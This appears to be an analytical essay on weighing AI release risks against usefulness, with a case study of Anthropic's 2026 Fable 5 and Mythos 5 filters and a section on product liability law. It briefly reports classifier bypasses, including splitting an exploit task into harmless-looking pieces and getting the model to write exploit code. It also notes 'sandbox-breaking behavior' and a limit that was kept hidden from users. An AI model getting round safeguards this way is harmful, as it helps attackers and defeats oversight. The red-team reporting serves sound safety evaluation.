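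Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the worker's disease. Each mine could argue that it made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all of them liable.

The claim that another risky model adds no further risk can also be false. It holds only if attackers know about the existing model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Accidents, such as harmful health advice, tend to increase with the number of users. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escaping would be nearly 2%.

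A fixed baseline shows how much risk has accumulated. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. But a fixed baseline can exaggerate how much harm one developer could prevent by holding back, and not every danger has one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no AI-free baseline.

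A developer deciding whether a filter is worth adding should therefore consider how much risk its system adds to the risk from today's tools, while a regulator should compare the total risk with a ceiling. If the ceiling in the example of 50 releases were one in 1,000 a year, the regulator would have to stop the 25th release, even though it would add no more risk than any of the 24 before it.

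## Harms and benefits with no common measure

Options below a ceiling can still differ in harms and benefits that no single unit measures. Suppose a developer could release a model that is good at biology in two forms. The open version would help a drug company finish a painkiller a year sooner, giving 5,000 patients an extra year of relief from severe pain. It would also raise the chance of a biological attack during that year by one in 100,000. The guarded version blocks most biology questions, much as Fable 5 did at first, so it brings neither the early drug nor the extra risk.

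If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the open version adds one expected death. Counting lives doesn't settle the choice, because the drug relieves pain but doesn't save lives. Caputo and colleagues call some benefits of AI "relatively incommensurable" with its risks, and say it is unclear how to compare economic growth with expected deaths from AI-aided terrorism. They suggest that standards focus on harm until researchers can measure benefits better. The comparison here would then omit the drug's benefit to 5,000 people in pain.

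### Why the comparison gets stuck

The developer's staff might disagree because the facts are uncertain. If the open version raised the chance of an attack by one in 1,000, it would add 100 expected deaths, and most of the staff might turn against it. Better evidence could end this kind of disagreement.

They might also agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Someone whose mother is in constant pain may give the drug more weight than someone who has worked on epidemics. More evidence won't help much here, so they need a fair way to decide whose weights count.

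There may also be no exact ranking. Even one person who knew all the facts and had settled values might find neither version better, without thinking them exactly equal. In that case, research and discussion would not identify a better one.

The developer can find out which problem it has by asking everyone to assume that the chance is exactly one in 100,000. If they now agree, they had disagreed about the facts. If each is confident but they still disagree, they disagree about how to weigh the harms and benefits. If individuals still can't decide, the developer can make one version slightly better and see whether they then prefer it. Philosophers have based an argument on this last test.

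### The small-improvement argument

Incommensurable things "lack a common measure", but Chang (2013) warns in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used the word for a jumble of loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. With a pay rise as the improvement, the argument runs:

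1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a small pay rise is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the pay rise is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, the pay rise would make the legal career better than the musical one. It doesn't, so they aren't equally good.

The legal career is therefore neither better than the musical one, nor worse, nor equal to it. The same reasoning applies to the biology model. Helping 5,001 patients is better than helping 5,000, but someone torn between the two versions would be unlikely to choose the open one because of the extra patient.

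The main reply is that the argument's examples show vagueness rather than incommensurability. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after their hairs are counted. Similarly, someone who says that neither career is better may be entitled to say only that neither is *clearly* better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument gives no way to tell these two situations apart. Other critics think that an exact ranking exists but that we don't know it.

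John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't exist together. Since "better than" is obviously vague, he concludes that there is no incommensurability. But his argument depends on a disputed principle about comparisons, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the many counterexamples to that principle weaken his case.

Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that the two careers are beyond comparison. She thinks they are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, beginning with Michelangelo and ending with one clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable to him. If Mozart is comparable to one sculptor in the series, a slight difference in creativity shouldn't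 make him incomparable to the next, so he must be comparable to Michelangelo as well. Critics reply that many small steps can add up to a difference that no single step makes, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's account may be the most useful for someone who has to choose. He says that two things are on a par if a rational person may prefer either one. A developer can test this, at least roughly, by checking whether each version ranks higher under at least one set of weights that a reasonable person could hold.

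### Putting a price on everything

Many economists would avoid the problem by converting every effect into money. For deaths they use the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012.

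Defenders of pricing say that officials already put a price on life whenever they refuse to spend more on safety, and that they do it badly if they don't realize it. For example, an agency that rejected road barriers costing $5 million per life saved, but spent $50 million on a tunnel alarm that saved one life, could have saved ten lives with the same money. Defenders also like willingness to pay because it is based on the choices people make about their own risks instead of the preferences of officials.

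The barrier example is a strong argument for counting lives saved per dollar, but it doesn't show that the agency must put a price on a life. The agency needs a price only to decide when to stop spending, or to compare deaths with something else, such as pain.

The developer has to make that comparison. If each patient would pay $2,500 for the extra year of relief, the early drug is worth $12.5 million. At the US Department of Transportation's figure, the expected death costs $14.2 million, so the guarded version is the better choice. But Lubin reports in *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* that the US Environmental Protection Agency has used about $11.7 million, which would make the open version better.

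Experts also disagree about who should count for more. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had doubled the value of a statistical life for children, but withdrew that guidance in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach.

Using willingness to pay to assess the biology model can also give more weight to rich people, who can pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk. The figures come from small, separate risks, so they may understate the harm of one attack that kills 100,000 people, which could be worse than 100,000 unconnected deaths because it could overwhelm hospitals and governments.

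A deeper objection is that money is the wrong kind of measure. Sunstein (1994) claims in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* that people value things in different ways that can't be reduced to one larger value and, separately, that they don't assess human goods along a single metric. Raz gives an example of what a single metric would miss. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it means to be a companion, so they can be indignant without thinking that companionship is worth more.

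Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. An official who has to divide a budget also can't refuse to compare the options. But people can accept Sunstein's claims and still make choices, and the claims are compatible with his support for assessing costs and benefits. An agency can list deaths, pain and money side by side without adding them up.

Pricing only one side of a comparison became a public dispute in January 2026, when the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It went on calculating what the rules cost companies. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) describes valuing the health benefits as a longstanding practice. Critics said that the change valued a life at zero. An EPA spokesperson replied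 that "dollars and cents don't define their worth", which an opponent of pricing might also have said.

The agency's stated reason was that the dollar figures had suggested more certainty than it had. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) adds that the agency will still estimate how much pollution each rule prevents, and that the Clean Air Act requires it to set limits without weighing industry's costs against a dollar value for health. The legal effect may therefore be smaller than the headlines suggested. Still, a reader who sees a cost of $50 million next to a number of tonnes can easily overlook the tonnes. If the developer doesn't want to put a dollar value on the expected death, it should report it as a death, and it should also report the patients' relief without a dollar value.

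### How medicine decides anyway

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly compares benefits and harms that have no common unit. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a table in which reviewers write down the evidence and its uncertainties for each of four subjects, along with their conclusions and reasons. They then write an overall judgement, and the table itself needs no score. The developer could fill in a similar table for the open version:

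| Subject in the FDA's table | Entry for the open biology model |
|---|---|
| The condition | How many people are in severe pain, and how it affects their lives |
| Current treatments | What existing painkillers fail to do, and which other research tools could speed up the new one |
| Benefit | An extra year of relief for 5,000 patients, if the drug works |
| Risk and how to manage it | An added one-in-100,000 chance of an attack, and what filters or vetting could do about it |

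The top two rows can change the answer even if the drug's own effects stay the same. The FDA may accept a serious risk, or more uncertainty, when patients have no other treatment. It accepts less when safer treatments exist, or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent an illness. Similarly, if a safer research tool would lead to the painkiller almost as soon, the open model would add little benefit to justify its risk.

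Reviewers can also change what they are judging. They may find that a lower dose keeps most of the benefit, or approve a drug only for the patients it helps most. When they can't tell who those patients are, the agency may refuse a drug that some people would willingly take.

The agency's assessment of opioids is the closest parallel to the case of a biological attack. It includes misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never meant to take the drug, so an opioid can fail the assessment even if its benefits outweigh its risks for patients.

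Makers of many medical devices have to show that a new device is "as safe and effective" as one already on the market. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018) uses a grid much like the one for choosing between AI configurations. The agency recommends a detailed assessment for trade-off cases. It also recommends one for some devices that the older device dominates, such as a device with equal benefit and more risk, perhaps because the maker may still be able to reduce the risk.

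In one of the guidance's invented examples, a laser for toenail fungus uses much less power than the older model and is safer, but it works for fewer patients. The agency would probably refuse to clear it. In another, a tool for spinal surgery cuts more deeply and could injure nerves or arteries, but it shortens operations and reaches difficult places more easily. The agency would probably clear it, with a label to help surgeons choose the right size.

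So a safer device can be rejected, at least under a rule that also protects effectiveness. The laser is a less clear example than it seems, because the maker's photographs didn't match its data. The agency might have accepted the same loss of benefit if the evidence had been reliable.

### Asking people how much risk they would accept

Regulators can also ask patients how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. In the simplest kind of study, a researcher describes a treatment and raises its stated risk step by step until the patient refuses it. The last risk the patient accepted is the *maximum acceptable risk* for that benefit.

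A more common method is to show people many pairs of treatments and ask which they would choose. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a treatment's appeal:

maximum acceptable risk = appeal of the benefit ÷ appeal lost per percentage point of risk

If relief from daily pain adds 1.2 units and each percentage point of risk of serious bleeding takes away 0.4, people would accept a 3% risk on average. Half of them might accept 5% and the other half only 1%, so researchers need to report the spread as well as the average.

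The FDA accepts such studies as evidence, and recognises that some patients will take a higher risk for a larger benefit while others won't. But RAPS (2021), an association of health regulation professionals, reported that under a draft of the drug guidance, patients' preferences would not be enough to overcome "significant safety issues or lack of therapeutic benefit".

The method works best when the same person gets the benefit and bears the risk. Most people who would die in a biological attack would never have needed the painkiller, so the developer would need to survey the public as well as patients. It should also check whether people's answers change when the risk falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million, because many people treat all tiny risks alike.

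### Weighing the size of each change

Surveys often ask whether safety is more important than usefulness, but nobody can answer that sensibly without knowing how much of each is at stake. *Swing weighting* asks about specific changes instead. Suppose the open model also works with records from drug trials, and the developer compares the two versions on three measures:

| Measure, over one year | Open version | Guarded version | Swing |
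|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given early relief | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Added chance of an attack, per million | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Trial patients whose records leak | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The developer asks a panel that includes patients, biosecurity experts and members of the public to imagine a version with the worst result on every measure. Each person then rates how valuable it would be to move each measure, one at a time, from its worst result to its best. Reducing the chance of an attack in this way counts as 100 points, and the other improvements are rated against it. A person who gives early relief 150 points thinks that helping those 5,000 patients is 1.5 times as valuable as avoiding the extra ten-in-a-million chance of an attack.

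With only two versions, the better one gets all the points for each measure. The open version therefore wins if

points for early relief > 100 + points for avoiding leaks

Suppose the panel's defensible ratings run from 60 to 180 for early relief and from 10 to 50 for avoiding leaks. If the developer tries every combination in those ranges, the open version wins in 42% of them and the guarded version in 58%.

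These percentages give every combination equal weight, but a panel might have better arguments for some than for others, so they don't measure how likely each version is to be the right choice. The break-even points are more informative. The guarded version always wins if early relief gets 110 points or fewer, and the open version always wins above 150, so the panel needs to argue only about the ratings in between.

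If the panel tries all possible weights to avoid arguing about which are defensible, the result depends on how the harms are divided into measures. When three weights can take any values that add up to 100%, the open version wins in a quarter of cases, because early relief has to get more than half of the total weight. If the developer splits leaks into two measures, one for stolen records and one for published records, the open version's share falls to an eighth, even though neither version has changed. The panel should therefore settle its ranges in advance, as well as its measures, and have a reason for each end of a range.

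### When neither wins throughout

A new option may be more useful than a more precise weight. Suppose the developer keeps the guarded version for the public and gives the open one to vetted scientists. This helps 4,000 patients and adds a one-in-a-million chance of an attack, but it leaks as many trial records as full release. On each measure, it gets points in proportion to how much of the swing it achieves:

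points for vetted access = (0.8 × points for early relief) + 90

Across the same ranges, this plan beats both of the others in 98% of combinations. The result depends on how well the vetting works. If vetted access added five in a million to the chance of an attack, instead of one in a million, this plan would be best in only 67% of combinations, and the guarded version would be best in the rest. The developer would then do better to test its vetting than to keep debating the weights. Approving a drug only for the patients who benefit most has the same advantage, since people with different needs don't all have to get the same product.

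When one decision has to cover everyone, there is a good case for choosing the option that is easier to reverse. The developer can release the guarded version and loosen its filters later, but it can't take back instructions that an attacker has already copied. Caution also does irreversible harm, because patients who wait a year for the painkiller can't get that year back. Reversibility is therefore a better reason for a short delay while the developer runs a particular test than for an open-ended delay.

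If the choice remains, someone has to make it and take responsibility for it. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation, not private companies, should settle how much risk society accepts. Courts that review such decisions may expect a ranking that doesn't exist. According to *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, some important policy choices involve reasons that can't all be compared on a common scale, and courts often fail to confront this. A public body should therefore publish the ranges it considered, admit that each option came out better under some of them, and give its reasons for the option it chose.

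Published reasons also protect against a series of choices that leads to a worse outcome. Suppose the body approves the open version, switches to the guarded one after a change of leadership, and later approves a new open version that helps only 4,900 patients at the same risk. If the open and guarded versions are on a par, each switch looks defensible, but the body ends up with a worse open version than it started with. Broome answers that choosing the guarded version over the original open one also means choosing it over any worse open one. The body may change its mind, but only by rejecting its earlier decision, so it would have to explain what was wrong with its published reasons before approving the new version.

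## A release decision in practice: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026 Anthropic faced much the same choice as the developer of the biology model. It had a model that was unusually good at biology and at breaking into computers, and it had to decide who could use it and how much to block. It changed its answer several times:

| Date | What happened | Who lost usefulness | What they could use instead |
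|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted partners | Everyone else | Older Claude models or competitors' models |
| 9 June | It released Fable 5 to the public with broad filters | Biologists and security staff | Opus 4.8, or Mythos 5 for some vetted partners |
| 12 June | US export controls led it to suspend both models | All users | Opus 4.8 or competitors' models |
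| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a stricter cyber filter | Programmers with harmless requests that looked risky | Opus 4.8 |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrowed the biology filter | Professional biologists | Opus 5 |

### One model, two products

The April partners in the programme, called Project Glasswing, were organisations that defend important software. Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?* puts their number at around 40. By June there were roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

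On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity filters. Fable 5 is the same model with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, which may give a slightly worse answer, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, developers who use Fable 5 in their own software get a refusal unless they set up a fallback.

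Anthropic could instead have limited the model to vetted partners until its filters improved. Biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, which is mostly what they got from Fable 5 anyway, and everyone else would have waited for the better model. The June release was therefore at least as useful to every group as waiting would have been.

It was riskier than waiting, though, because someone might get past the filters. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic said that outside testers had found none in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

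Another option was a narrower biology filter. Anthropic had long blocked a small set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams wrote their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Such help would be useful to plant scientists, but it might also be useful to someone designing a fungus to attack crops.

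### What the filters cost users

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. In the others, the loss depended on how much worse Opus 4.8 was than Fable 5. According to Financial Express, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 was 5% better overall. If that gap applied to every session with a fallback, and 5% of sessions had one, the average loss across all sessions would be 5% × 5%, or 0.25%.

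Hardly anyone would have lost that amount. Most users lost nothing, but a biologist might trigger the filter in nearly every session, on the work where the model was furthest ahead. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5.

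A better fallback model also reduces the loss without any change to the filter. By August, blocked biology questions went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 on five of seven benchmarks. The safeguards explain part of this, because on two of those benchmarks Fable 5 scored zero on any task where they intervened. One of the two tested business workflows, and Fable 5 scored 17.1% on it to Opus 5's 26.9%. A company that wanted an agent for such work might have done better with Opus 5, the supposedly weaker model.

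### The export controls

The controls of 12 June required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

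The marginal risk from this bypass seems to have been small. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but if it is right, attackers could still use other models to do what the report had revealed. Glasswing partners, however, lost a tool for defending their software.

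The government may still have had a reason to act. A method that worked on one kind of request might have worked on others, and nobody could rule that out in a day. This is a good argument for a short suspension while experts check. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

Fable 5 came back the next day with a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work, so the new classifier made the model less useful while preventing little harm. But if Fable 5 would otherwise have stayed offline, even the programmers whose requests were flagged were better off with the new classifier.

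### The August filter as a test of the June one

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology filter and retrained the filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional researchers could not use it for drug development.

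This update gives a rough test of the June setting. If the new filter catches every harmful request that the old one caught, it dominates the old one, and most of the biology blocking in June prevented no harm. If it misses more harmful requests than the old one did, Anthropic accepted extra risk in exchange for the 85%.

The published evidence doesn't show whether the new filter misses more harmful requests than the old one. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate for either filter. If the old filter missed one harmful request in 1,000 and the new one missed two, both would "generally trigger", but the new one would let through twice as many dangerous answers. Anthropic could settle this by running both filters on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publishing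 how many each missed.

Even if the new filter missed no more than the old one, Anthropic didn't have it in June. The company argues in its defence that holding Fable 5 back until the filters were much better would have delayed every other use by "weeks or months". The new filter arrived 59 days after the launch. Excluding the suspension, the public had about 40 days of access to Fable 5 that it would have gone without if Anthropic had waited for the new filter.

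That is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic should have waited, but a weaker one to someone who thinks it should have started earlier. Anthropic had known since April that a public release would need new safeguards, but it doubled the staff working on the cyber safeguards only in the month before launch. A similar effort on the biology filter in April might have produced the August version by June, though an outsider can't tell.

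### Risk described in words

Anthropic published much less about the harm it avoided than about how often its filters interrupted people. For known biological weapons, the June system card calls the remaining risk "low but still not negligible". For new kinds of weapon, it says that the safeguards "significantly reduce" the risk compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. Filters on the public version can't prevent a state from getting the unfiltered model by other means, such as stealing its files, and the system card says that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting it.

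Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September release, also calls the risk from known biological weapons low, without estimating how much harm the filters prevent. Its cyber chapter reports that the classifiers flagged every request in a test set of harmful ones. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get past them and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers split the job into harmless-looking pieces and finished the exploit with a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1, but if it is wrong, an attacker gains something by using both.

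These figures measure how often the filters fail in tests but not how much harm they prevent. By Anterola and colleagues' estimate for a model like Mythos Preview, the filters would have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm that public access adds to bring that harm below $1 billion a year. A perfect score on a fixed set of requests doesn't show that the filters prevent that much, because attackers keep changing their requests.

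Ratings in words are also hard to compare over time. In June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misaligned behaviour "very low". In September it raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A reader can't tell from those words whether the expected harm had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

### The critics

Many security specialists thought the filters hurt defenders rather than attackers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, founder Katie Moussouris points out that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day. She expects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign or downloadable models.

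Her argument is strongest for tasks that other models can already do. Anthropic partly agrees, saying it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding a vulnerability only if other widely available models can't find it. But its safety margin also blocked a large fraction of low-risk security work.

The argument is weaker for writing exploits, where Mythos 5 had a real lead. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Attackers could not have got the same help from Anthropic's other models.

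Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks made a related argument for wide release. He told Help Net Security that an ability held by only 200 organisations hardly helps the industry, and that defenders can keep up with attackers only when everyone can check their own code. Fable 5 provided little of that benefit at first because its filters sent much of the code-checking work to Opus 4.8.

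AI researchers objected to a different safeguard, a limit on Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. Anthropic imposed it at launch without telling users, out of concern about speeding up rivals with weaker safeguards. According to unofficial notes on jc-aiwiki, the first version of the system card included an estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Futurism quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was saying that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Within two days, the company apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback.

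This limit affected a small share of traffic, but keeping it secret made it more harmful than that share suggests. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or the limit had weakened the answer, and might have dropped a good idea. A buyer comparing Fable 5 with another model couldn't have measured how much the limit reduced its performance either.

Others doubted that the safeguards were strong enough. On launch day, Semafor called their strength the big question, because Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were likely to attract attackers. The Amazon report partly supported these doubts, but the bypass it described was minor. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category of its own scale.

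Filters can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If they switched to models with weaker safeguards, some of the risk that Anthropic avoided would have shifted to those models.

### Fewer blocks, and more ways around them

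Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Automated attacks suggested that its safeguards were about as hard to bypass as Fable 5's. But Anthropic had also decided to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It is still not allowed to write exploits or to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Part of the 60% reduction therefore comes from a new judgement about which work is worth the risk, so the reduction doesn't make Fable 5.1 clearly better than the June filter.

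Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further 60% drop in cyber blocks and 40% drop in biology blocks, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. If the successive cuts applied to the same kind of traffic, cyber blocks would be down about 84% since July and biology blocks about 91% since launch.

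Users probably lose more from each remaining cyber block now, though. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable has improved a great deal, but blocked cyber requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in June.

People whose work the filters block can apply for vetted access. The Cyber Verification Program began by offering Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber restrictions, and now includes Mythos 5.2. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place, so biologists can get help with their research without also getting help with hacking. Anthropic runs this second program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

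Companies that don't join the cyber programme can use Claude Security, a narrower tool available to any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. It uses Mythos to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers get the model's best defensive skill but can't ask it for an attack. This probably helps many of the organisations that Moussouris expected to be left out, but only if they pay for the Enterprise plan.

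OpenAI seems to divide its products in a similar way. In Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2, most of OpenAI's scores are for GPT-6 Astra, but its cybersecurity score is for a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber. This suggests that Astra's public version has limits on cyber work, although the table doesn't list them.

Google made a choice closer to the one Anthropic made in April. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that the company would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. Withholding the model avoids relying on filters to stop public misuse, but it keeps the model from people with no interest in biology or hacking. An accountant could use Fable for spreadsheets, probably without ever triggering a filter, but had to wait for Argon.

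## How product, chemical and workplace safety law limits the sacrifice it demands

Apart from the export controls in June, Anthropic decided for itself how much of Fable 5's usefulness to give up. Makers of tools or paint and employers have less freedom, because a court or regulator can find that they should have used something safer, even if it worked less well.

Laws that require a safer option must also limit how much worse that option can be. American product liability law mostly weighs the lost usefulness against the gain in safety. EU chemicals law can forbid the most hazardous substances wherever a suitable substitute exists. British workplace law requires a precaution unless the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

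### A reasonable alternative design

People injured by a product in the United States can sue its maker over a defective design. Most courts expect them to identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a safer version that the maker could have sold instead. The best-known statement of this test is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under that section, which Justice Zarella quotes in *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and its omission "renders the product not reasonably safe". The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would apply a similar test to AI systems.

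The jury compares the safety gain with everything the alternative makes worse. In the New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model instructions to juries, the disadvantages to count include "diminished usefulness or diminished safety". Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, explain that they drafted section 2(b) to capture Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which requires a precaution if

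burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose the office's two mail agents were rival designs of one product. Choosing the read-only design would cost $4,000 in lost work and avoid $2,100 of expected harm, so the formula wouldn't require it. The formula would require it if the lost work were worth only $1,000. A leaked file might not support a real claim, though, because some states, such as Texas, require an injury, a death or damage to property for a product liability claim.

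A maker doesn't have to choose the best design, either. Under the New Jersey instructions, several designs of the same product can all be reasonably safe, so a jury may clear a maker whose design was slightly worse on balance than the one the injured person proposed.

Texas adds a stricter limit. Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a safer design must prevent the injury or significantly reduce its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control. Suppose a guard would prevent most injuries from a saw but stop it from making a third of its usual cuts. A jury that weighed the injuries against the lost usefulness could require the guard if the injuries were bad enough. In Texas the guard would probably fail however many injuries it prevented, because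 the loss of usefulness is substantial, although the statute gives no percentage for "substantially".

Courts have also had to decide how much safer the alternative design must be. West Virginia's model jury instructions used to require a design that "eliminated" the risk. Judith Shears sued the maker of a surgical mesh that had worn into her bladder, and her expert was ready to testify that two other materials were far less likely to do so. The trial judge excluded his evidence on alternative designs because neither material eliminated the risk. Writing for the state's highest court in *Shears v. Ethicon, Inc.*, Justice Bunn (2024) rejected that standard and held that the alternative need only have substantially reduced the risk. The old wording would have defeated almost any claim, since few safer designs remove a risk completely.

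### Who has to find the alternative

The injured person usually has to prove that a better design existed. Nevada's highest court refused to impose this requirement, in a ruling excerpted in CALI's teaching text *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*. The court called the requirement fundamentally unfair, because the maker may control all the necessary information and in some cases no reasonable alternative may exist. Nevada instead uses a consumer-expectation test, which asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Clune (2024) argues that every state should offer this test alongside one that weighs a product's risk against its usefulness.

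Zarella objects that consumers often have little idea how safe a design should be. Twerski and Henderson argue that jurors applying the test draw on their own experience instead of the evidence, which leaves the result to the jury's whim. They also examined states that claim not to require an alternative design. In Connecticut, where the supreme court refused to require one in 1997, they found no reported case in which an ordinary design claim reached a jury without one. They were defending a rule they had written, but the finding suggests that dropping the formal requirement changes less than its critics hope.

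New Jersey shifts part of the burden of proof to the maker, which has a complete defence if it proves that no practical alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. Such a rule would make a large difference for AI, because a developer can run the same model with dozens of filter settings and record how much each one reduces its usefulness, while an injured outsider would have to guess which setting to propose.

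### When the safer design is a different product

A maker can also argue that the proposed alternative is a different product. The leading Texas case is *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995). Cipriano Shears was driving a front-end loader in a warehouse when another loader hit him from behind. Caterpillar had supplied the machine with a 700-pound protective cage over the driver's seat, and both sides agreed that the cage would have prevented his injuries. His employer had removed it so the loader could fit between the decks of ships.

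Shears's expert said that Caterpillar should have made the cage permanent and sold loaders of different sizes for different jobs. A jury found the removable cage unreasonably dangerous and awarded Shears $5 million. The Texas Supreme Court reversed the judgment because nobody had shown a safer loader that could do all the same jobs. Justice Gonzalez, writing for the court, gave the example of a motorcycle, which would be safer with two more wheels and a cab but would then be a different vehicle.

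The result depends on how the court described the task. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the warehouse had a low ceiling, so a loader with a fixed cage could probably have done the work Shears was doing that day, though it would have been useless between a ship's decks. The court compared the designs across every job the loader could do, so the needs of ship unloaders settled the design for everyone. It did this partly because the expert hadn't explained how buyers would pay for several machines.

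*Genie Industries v. Matak* (2015) shows a court examining smaller changes. Genie made a portable lift that raises a worker 40 feet. Four legs, called outriggers, keep it from tipping over, each with a jack that presses against the floor. Walter Matak was at the top when a colleague loosened two of the jacks to roll the lift to a new spot, and the fall killed him. His family's side proposed four designs:

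| Proposed change | How it would work | The court's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic lowering | Releasing an outrigger makes the platform descend | It might not descend far enough, and a sudden movement could endanger someone near live wires |
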